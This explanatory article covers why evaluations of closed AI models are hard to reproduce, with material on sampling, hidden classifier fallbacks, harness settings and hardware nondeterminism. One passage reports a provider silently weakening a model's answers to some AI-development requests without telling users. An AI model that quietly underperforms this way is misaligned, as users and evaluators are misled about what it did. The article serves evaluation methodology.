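# Reproducing evaluations of closed commercial AI models and explaining their wrong answers

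## Closed models, benchmarks and what it means to reproduce a result

A closed AI model is one that outsiders can use only through a company's chat product or programming interface. The company keeps private the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), its training data and the software that serves its answers. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers, businesses and governments test such models to compare products, judge whether a model is fit for a particular use, or learn what it gets wrong. This section considers whether somebody else can repeat such a test and get the same result, and whether anyone outside the company can find out why a model gave a wrong answer.

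### From a prompt to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short runs of characters, often words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model itself only computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens. Other software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

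Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Canberra, 0.2 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. The simplest rule is to always pick the most probable token. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that few systems do this today. Most draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so this model would name the wrong city in three answers out of ten, even though its most probable answer is right.

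Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the probabilities above are for a temperature of 1, then lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises Canberra's probability to 0.91 and reduces Sydney's to 0.07. Raising it to 2 gives 0.52 for Canberra and 0.28 for Sydney. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

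Evaluators used to set the temperature to zero in the hope of getting the same answer twice, but some commercial models no longer allow this. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 does not accept a temperature, and OpenRouter silently ignores any value a user sends. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a similar service. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* got a similar error from a small GPT-5 model, which accepted only the value 1. Even where zero is available, outputs vary somewhat because of the provider's systems.

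These requests go through an API, a programming interface that lets a program send the model a prompt and get the answer back. An API usually has several endpoints, each an address that is supposed to serve one particular model.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions together with a way of marking the answers. Each question is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. (Usage wobbles here. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what many people call a benchmark.)

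The harness is the evaluator's own software, which sends the questions, handles any tools and memory the test allows, and collects the answers. The harness matters most when the model works as an agent, acting over many steps and using tools such as a browser. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

A grader marks the model's answers. It can be a few lines of code that compare each answer with a key, which is cheap and consistent but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. It can be a person, who is slow and expensive. It can also be a second language model with marking instructions, which can handle free text but may not give the same mark twice. Evaluators often use a closed model as the grader, so the marking also depends on a company's product. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source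 AI*, points out that such studies can no longer be repeated once a company retires one of the models used as graders.

A grader's verdict can also be wrong. Anthropic describes an airline-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen.

The last step is to turn marks into a score, which evaluators can do in different ways. With three attempts per task, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials scores 98% if one success is enough and 42% if all three attempts must succeed. Anyone repeating the evaluation needs to know which of these scores the original team reported.

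### What an evaluator can see

Outsiders have more or less access depending on how a company offers its model. The table goes from least to most.

| Form of access | What the evaluator gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The text that an ordinary user sees | Often the exact model; the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools and sampling settings |
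| API, text only | Text, in bulk, with control over the prompt and some settings | The probabilities behind the text; whatever else the provider runs between request and answer |
| API with log probabilities | Text, plus the logarithm of the probability of each token and sometimes of a few alternatives | The rest of the distribution; the model's internal workings |
| Downloadable weights (an open-weight model) | A fixed copy to run at will, the full distribution and every internal computation | Usually the training data |
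| Fully open model | All of this, plus the training data, the training code and checkpoints saved along the way | Very little |

Log probabilities, or logprobs, save evaluators a great deal of work. In the Australian example, an evaluator who sees only text has to ask the question many times to estimate Sydney's probability of 0.2, and after a hundred requests the estimate is still uncertain by about four percentage points either way. A logprob of −1.61 for Sydney gives that probability immediately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that logprobs would also let evaluators testing for dangerous abilities estimate directly how a model's performance is distributed.

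Access to logprobs has become inconsistent. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report an error message to the effect that reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before answering) do not support logprobs, although some users still got them from GPT-5.1.

The step from an API to downloadable weights is much larger. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the whole distribution for any input. An evaluator who has these can keep a copy that no company can change or withdraw. But answering some questions about why a model behaves as it does also requires the training data or the training code, which only a fully open model includes.

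The literature often sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Most current third-party evaluations are black-box, meaning the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Definitions of grey-box access vary. *Expanding External Access* defines it as a limited view into the model, including logprobs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as a view of the deployment around the model, such as logs, system prompts and records of tool use. A business that runs a chatbot on another company's model, with full logs but no logprobs, has black-box access by the first definition and grey-box access by the second. It is therefore safer to specify what the evaluator has access to than to rely on these labels.

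### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed well over a dozen definitions of reproducibility from across the sciences and found no agreed one. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, distinguishes reproducibility (another team gets the same result with the original team's materials) from replicability (another team gets it with materials of its own). *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), a study that set out to repeat earlier work on commercial models, fitted neither definition, because it used the original materials, which were often incomplete, with models that could have changed in the meantime.

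For closed models it helps to keep three things apart:

- the same outputs: an identical request brings back an identical answer;
- the same score: a repeat of the whole run, with the same questions and settings, gives the same total within a stated margin;
- the same conclusion: other people, with a fresh test of their own, arrive at the same finding about the model.

Others make similar distinctions. Gundersen separates reproducing an experiment's outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, distinguish technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. They treat testing a result afresh as the last tier of reproducibility, whereas for Gundersen a new and different experiment corroborates a hypothesis and reproduces nothing. The disagreement is partly about words, but Gundersen's distinction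 matters because a rerun can raise confidence in a result without adding any evidence for the broader claim that people base on it.

Suppose a team puts 100 school chemistry questions to a closed model, once each. The model always gets 72 of them right and 12 wrong, and it gets each of the other 16 right half the time. The first run yields 80 correct answers. The next day the team repeats the run and gets 80 again, but hardly any answer has the same wording. Four questions the model got right the first time are now wrong, and four it got wrong are now right. The team has reproduced the score but not the outputs. An exact match takes some luck, but a close one is to be expected because only the 16 unsteady questions can change the total, and they give it a standard deviation of just two points ($\sqrt{16 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}$).

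The team concludes that the model can answer four in five school chemistry questions. A second team then writes 100 new questions from the same syllabus, and the model gets 62 right. Luck in the choice of questions explains some of the 18-point gap, but probably not all, since the standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 6 points. The first team's questions may have been easier, or they may have been on the internet for years and been included in the model's training data. The first team will still get about 80 every time it reruns its benchmark, because each rerun uses the same questions.

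The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions adds random variation. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wider error bars would not have helped the chemistry team if the model had trained on the team's questions, though, because they account for chance in the selection of questions, not for bias from questions the model has already seen.

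*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a real case in which the three had different outcomes. The study sent identical requests, two to five times each, to eight models on a commercial service. The models were open, but Sarkar accessed them as one would a closed model, through endpoints that someone else ran. Each request asked the model to list the structural parts of a prompt. The average overlap between repeated lists, on a scale where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most. All the lists matched in only 35 of 127 combinations of prompt and model, so the outputs mostly failed to reproduce. Sarkar then redrew the sample of prompts thousands of times to test whether the ranking of the models would change. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the draws. The first-placed model stayed first in only 68%,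 which is unsurprising because it had completed just three prompts. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of the eight endpoints, so nobody could run the study again as designed.

Many authors now guard against this by archiving every response. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, both publish their saved data, so anyone can recompute the published figures without calling a model. This is useful because it exposes mistakes in the analysis, but it is weaker than reproduction in any of the three senses above because nobody measures the model a second time.

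### A repeatable error with no explanation

When a model is withdrawn, the answer to the first question, whether a result can be repeated, depends on which sense of "reproduce" is meant. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue Codex, a closed model for writing code that nearly a hundred papers had used, according to Blankvoort. With Codex gone, researchers can never obtain the same outputs and scores again. They can still test a conclusion from those papers again, but only if it was about more than Codex.

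An error can be reproducible in every sense and still be unexplained. Suppose a closed model is asked a thousand times what year a town's bridge opened and answers "1931" every time, when the correct year is 1913. Other teams ask in their own words and also get 1931. The training data may include a web page with two digits swapped. The model may have confused two bridges, or it may have no information about this one and produce a plausible year. A search tool behind the interface may fetch the wrong page each time. Any of these would produce the same thousand replies, so asking another thousand times would not help identify the cause.

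The test itself may be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken, so the evaluator should first check that the answer key is correct.

After that, progress depends on access. With the weights, an evaluator could run the model without the search tool and see whether it still gives 1931. With the training data, the evaluator could look for the page with the swapped digits. *AI Forensics* is organised around the claim that what an investigation can establish depends first of all on what the investigator can access. With only the API, an evaluator can still reword the question, ask about other bridges, and see how the answers change.

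## Whether a score measures the model or the service around it

An evaluator who sends questions to a closed model is testing more than the model. Other software handles each request before the model sees it and each answer before the evaluator does. The served system is everything between request and answer. Besides the model itself, its main parts are:

- the system prompt;
- filters, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, which inspect requests and answers and can block them;
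- routing, the rules that decide which model gets a request;
- tools, such as web search;
- the model's intermediate reasoning, which companies often hide;
- decoding settings, such as the temperature.

Any of these parts can change a score. A search tool can supply a fact the model does not know, and a filter can leave a blank where the model would have given the right answer. The company could switch the parts off one at a time to measure what each contributes, but an outsider can switch off only what the API allows and often does not know which parts were active. A score from an API therefore measures the model and the other parts together. To credit it to the model alone, an evaluator has to assume that the other parts made no difference, or made the same difference to every model in the comparison. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show that those assumptions can be badly wrong.

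### Two models under one name

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company offered a small group of cybersecurity organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This rerouting is called a fallback. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of caution, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

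Benchmarks contain far more hard science and security questions than ordinary sessions do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company that tested Fable before launch, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, 20.9% of Fable's trials switched to Opus partway through, according to Anthropic figures reported by Digital Applied (2026).

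*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, explains that what happened to a flagged question depended on how the evaluator reached the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, Opus took over automatically. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the answer itself didn't mention it. Through the API, a flagged question produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either mark the question as failed or arrange for Opus to try it. Two teams could therefore put the same questions to "Claude Fable 5", and one could get a mixture of two models' answers while the other got refusals on the flagged questions.

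### Where 37.6 points came from

The effect is clearest on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of the refusals, and the resulting score was 93.18%. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *The Batch* reports that Fable scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond on that basis and dropped from second place to 94th.

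Let $r$ be the share of questions that Fable refused, $a$ its accuracy on the questions it did answer, and $b$ the accuracy of Opus on the refused ones. Assuming that the two scores come from one set of answers marked in two ways, they are:

$$(1-r)\,a + r\,b = 0.9318 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-r)\,a = 0.5556$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $rb = 0.3762$. So the 37.6 points are the share of all questions where Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, and they don't measure how much science Fable knows.

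The two published scores narrow down Fable's refusal rate and both models' accuracy without determining them exactly. Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus got that many right, and at most 44.4%, because Fable answered the other 55.6% correctly itself. Fable was therefore right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered, and Opus on between 85% and 100% of the questions Fable refused. The lower published score is far below Fable's accuracy on the questions it attempted. The higher score is within the possible range for that accuracy, but Opus supplied two in five of the correct answers it includes.

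An evaluator can remove the remaining uncertainty by also publishing the number of fallbacks. Vals AI did so in September 2026 for the next version, Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Fallbacks changed the score most on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). They occurred in 195 of its 262 tasks, and when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures, the score fell from 22.90% (60 tasks) to 10.69% (28 tasks).

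Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, and the system passed 32 of the other 195, or 16%. Both published scores are far below 42%. But 42% does not measure Fable's ability on the whole benchmark either, because the classifiers did not pick tasks at random, and the 67 they did not pick may have been easier.

### Three evaluators, three scoring rules

Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and *Agents' Last Exam* all encountered Fable 5's fallbacks in June, and each handled them differently. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than a thousand long professional tasks, developed with over 250 industry experts.

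| Evaluator | What happened to flagged requests | How common they were | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Answers from Opus counted towards Fable's score | About 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index | 64.9 on the index |
| Vals AI | One score with answers from Opus, another with refusals as failures | Nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | 75.14% and 74.92% on the Vals Index; 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
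| *Agents' Last Exam* | Separate scores for tasks that Fable did alone and tasks in which Opus took part | About 35% of tasks | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with Opus, 22.0% combined |

Blending the two models' answers, as Artificial Analysis did, makes Fable look more like Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus. But Opus answered 9% of the questions counted in Fable's score, and on those the two should do about equally well. Nearly all of the lead must therefore come from the other 91%, where the gap between the models was a little wider than the published one.

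The effect of refusals on a score depends heavily on the benchmark. According to Vals AI, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score by 0.22 points on the company's main index and by 37.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The index alone would therefore give an accurate picture of how little the safeguards mattered for the kinds of work it covers, but would badly understate their effect on science questions.

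*Agents' Last Exam* came closest to isolating the model. On the tasks that Fable did alone, its pass rate was 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Comparing all the models on this subset is better than setting Fable's untouched tasks against everyone else's full results, because the classifiers' choice of tasks then affects each model alike. With the diverted tasks included, Fable fell to 22.0% and GPT-5.5 stood at 24.0%, so the gap between them doubled from one point to two. (These figures do not quite add up. If 35% of tasks were diverted, a plain average of 22.8% and 17.6% would be about 21%. A combined score of 22.0% implies a share nearer 15%, so the team probably counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.)

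Fallback rates are hard to compare because the sources use different units. Anthropic counted sessions. Artificial Analysis counted tasks, but for Fable 5.1 in September it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of output tokens. A fall from 8% of tasks to 4% of tokens does not mean that fallbacks halved, because one long programming job can produce as many tokens as many short science questions.

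### The same name with a stricter filter

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch, when the US government applied export controls to it, and restored it on July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocked a reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It announced no change to the model.

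Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares scores from before and after Fable 5's return. Mercor is a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, and its programming benchmark, APEX-SWE, has two kinds of task. On integration tasks, where the agent builds something, Fable's score fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On observability tasks, where the agent must find a fault using records from running software, it fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The overall score fell roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. On a separate benchmark of agent work in professional services, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

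Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, and the pattern supports this. The loss is almost entirely in debugging, where Anthropic had predicted more false alarms, and a general decline in the model would probably have shown up elsewhere too. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on the debugging tasks alone, it would have had to replace Fable in nearly four out of five of them to bring the score down to 50.33%. That rate is close to the 74% of SRE Bench tasks in which Vals AI later recorded a fallback. Counting the fallbacks in Mercor's own logs would test the explanation directly.

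Mercor also writes that the re-released model "seems to struggle with diagnosis". If the classifier is the cause, this wrongly attributes the problem to Fable. Fable may be as good at diagnosis as it was in June, with a weaker model now doing much of the diagnosing. A company choosing a debugging assistant would care about the lower score either way, but a researcher trying to explain the errors would waste a lot of time looking for a weakness in Fable.

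### What Anthropic made visible

Evaluators could find the fallbacks to Opus if they looked in the right place, but at launch Anthropic also intervened in a way they could not detect. Fortune (2026) reported that for some requests about developing AI, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately limited its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. A hidden limit is the worst case for an evaluator, because a weakened answer looks exactly like a genuine failure of the model.

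Anthropic's later documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a more open arrangement. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. These areas now include a separate category for requests that could help develop competing AI models, so these can also produce a visible refusal. If the user has turned on fallbacks, the response names the model that produced the answer, a marker shows where one model handed over to another, and a usage record lists each attempt. An evaluator who keeps these records can calculate $r$ for any benchmark.

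Fallbacks are still easy to undercount in tests that run over many steps. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them. One flagged step near the start of a long task can therefore leave most of the work to the weaker model, yet an evaluator who counts only the markers would record a single fallback. Evaluators can get the right count from the model name and usage record on each turn.

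Anthropic also does not publish each model's default routing, and its recommended fallbacks can change. An evaluator can avoid relying on these defaults by naming the fallback models in advance. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a setting for this and records a refusal if every listed model declines. Anyone who repeats a test of Fable needs to know the first team's fallback setting, questions and temperature.

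None of these records help with silent interventions like the one at launch. Outsiders have to rely on what a company discloses to know whether it still uses such interventions.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

Anthropic controlled the classifiers, but evaluators choose the harness, which can affect a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives every model the same deliberately simple harness. With that harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

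OpenAI was puzzled by the low score of a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to how the official test harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

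OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it when the conversation gets too long. The model scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

On the 25 public games that OpenAI used, the settings raised the score from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%, so OpenAI's "tripled" is accurate. The official headline score is lower, at 7.8%, because ARC Prize uses unpublished tasks for it. Of the difference between 7.8% and 38.3%, the settings account for 25 points and the change of tasks for the other 5.5.

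The experiment is good evidence that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but much weaker evidence of how the model ranks against others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 got that score in ARC Prize's own test, and it might also have done better with different settings. It is also unclear what GPT-5.6 Sol would score on the unpublished tasks under the new settings. If those tasks lowered its score by the same 5.5 points as before, it would get about 33% and beat Opus 5, but if they lowered it by the same proportion, it would get about 22% and lose.

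ARC Prize later ran a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on the unpublished tasks in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that at maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The tasks were the same, so the difference comes from the harness.

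The harness even changes how much the model gains from thinking for longer, which seems to have nothing to do with memory. Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score in the Standard harness, while every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

The dispute also bears on how people explain errors, because an observer can describe a model's mistakes accurately and still be wrong about the cause. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces to identify where earlier models went wrong. OpenAI's staff saw similar confusion in replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, which deliberated at length over each move and made little progress. They then checked what the model could see at each step and found that much of the confusion came from what the harness had deleted.

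### Which setup is fair

ARC Prize argues that a plain, shared harness makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and gives every company the same conditions. It also argues that a truly general intelligence should solve these games using only its own visible notes. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning in view and run that way in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions that customers seldom encounter. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but a shared harness does put a model at a disadvantage if the company trained it to rely on something the harness removes.

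According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the conditions were unequal even by ARC Prize's own standard.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, drew what seems a sensible line. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's API users, even though these will differ between companies, as long as the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores for this reason. However, the second, higher score depends on a part of the served system that ARC Prize cannot inspect, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter passes back to OpenAI's model at each step is in a form ARC Prize cannot read.

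The argument over Fable 5 is similar. *The Batch* calls an evaluation "pure" if it tries to measure Fable without influence from Opus, and "practical" if it includes the refusals and fallbacks that users meet. People who follow the progress of AI, or worry about what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, need the pure score because answers from Opus are noise to them. A biology laboratory deciding whether to pay for Fable needs the practical score, since Fable's knowledge of biology is no use to it if Opus answers all its questions.

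Neither score is easy to get. Scoring the model alone would require access to a version without the classifiers, and *The Batch* points out that the public cannot use such a version anyway. A score for the whole service can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier, as it did in July. That score is also useful only to people whose questions resemble the benchmark's. Fable refused around 40% of GPQA Diamond, but a law firm would see a far lower rate. Evaluators would probably help readers most by publishing how many tasks the requested model handled alone, how it did on them, and how the system did on the rest, so that readers can work out whichever score they need.

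A company can also let an evaluator test the model separately from the service around it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to both the final model and a version it calls "railfree", presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own harness, Codex. With access like this, an evaluator can run the same tasks with and without the safeguards and measure the difference. The conditions were that METR work under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team approve the report before METR published it.

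## Why the same question can get a different answer later

An evaluator who has recorded every fallback and fixed every setting in the harness can still send the same questions again and get different answers. There are three reasons for this:

- sampling: at any temperature above zero, the software draws tokens at random on purpose;
- numerical nondeterminism: rounding makes the model's probabilities come out slightly differently from one request to the next, which can change an answer even at temperature zero;
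- change: the company has altered, replaced or withdrawn the model.

Repeating a test often enough averages out the random draws and most of the rounding, but it cannot bring back an old version of a model. The causes are also hard to tell apart from outside, because the evaluator sees only that the answer is different.

### How other people's requests change an answer

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so identical requests should get identical answers, but they often don't. The usual explanation was at best incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains the cause in detail.

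Different answers can start with rounding. Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the total of several numbers can depend on the order in which the computer adds them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

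Rounding errors vary only when the order of addition changes, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that divide work among many cores. When a model is answering requests, the programs that do its arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, hardly ever let each core add its result to a running total as soon as it finishes. Many people blamed that method for the variation, since it makes the order depend on which core is fastest. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

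The order of the additions changes with the number of requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Each core computes whole sums by itself when the batch is large enough to keep all the cores busy. Otherwise, the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals, which adds the numbers in a different order and gives a slightly different result. The size of the batch depends on how much traffic other users are sending.

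The server is still deterministic in the sense that it would compute the same answers if everybody sent exactly the same requests again. But a single user cannot see or control what other users send, so the answers vary for that user.

The numerical differences between runs are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, the token "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" has 43.91%. In the other, "have" is just ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. After that token, the model is continuing two different texts, and the answers can differ more with every token.

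Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

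Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 one time and into fewer, larger pieces another time, depending on how many cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel always uses a fixed piece size, such as 256, which gives three full pieces and a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

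The new kernels are slower than standard software. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of around 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines Lab had not tried hard to make them fast, so the gap could shrink. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

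Testers can't install any of this on a closed model; the company would have to, and it would have to accept slower answers for the sake of the few customers who need repeatable ones. Even then, the guarantee would hold only for the same chips and software, so moving the model to new hardware could change some answers even if the weights stayed the same.

### From different wording to different scores

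Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right, because Queens is part of New York City, so no sensible grader would mark them differently. Yuan and colleagues tested whether rounding also changes scores. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero in twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. (Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from their paper as an example of the explanation it rejects. The experiment fits the batch-size account well, though, since batch size is one of the things it varied.)

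The effect was largest for a reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve setups. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. A similar-sized model that does not write out its reasoning had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24. On MATH500, which has 500 easier problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

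Rounding errors affect reasoning models more because these models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Two candidates for the next token are often almost equally likely, so a small error can change which one the model picks and the text that follows. The usual 16-bit number format makes this worse because it keeps so few digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model's variation on AIME'24 disappeared.

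Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a closed model because it requires control over the hardware and batch size, but they can measure the combined effect by repeating a test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making models deterministic, and its position has some merit for evaluation. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two ways, one usually leading to the right result and the other to a wrong one. A deterministic server would choose the same opening every time, so the evaluator would record either a reliable success or a reliable failure, even though a trivial change to the question might have reversed it. Determinism is very useful for debugging and for checking somebody else's run, but a single deterministic run is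 not a more accurate measurement of what the model can do. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic only for people who make a single run at temperature zero. For people who can do more runs, they recommend several with random sampling, reporting the average with error bars.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. In Sarkar's study of prompt structure, the larger of two Mistral models gave slightly more consistent lists than the smaller one, but it found 84% of the parts that the prompts explicitly marked, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

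### Easy questions, asked again

For users, the practical question is how often a model gets something wrong that it normally gets right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Humanity’s First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, using questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, in families of four close variants, and the team tested 18 models on it.

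The best five models got between 96% and 98% of answers right on a single attempt. Given several tries at a family of related questions, they always got at least one right. But when they had to answer every repeat and variant correctly, their average fell to 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a model from one of Google's competitors had the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4%.

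Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. The fall is still worth reporting because a business that automates a task needs it to work every time. An average can obscure large differences between attempts, especially for the weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

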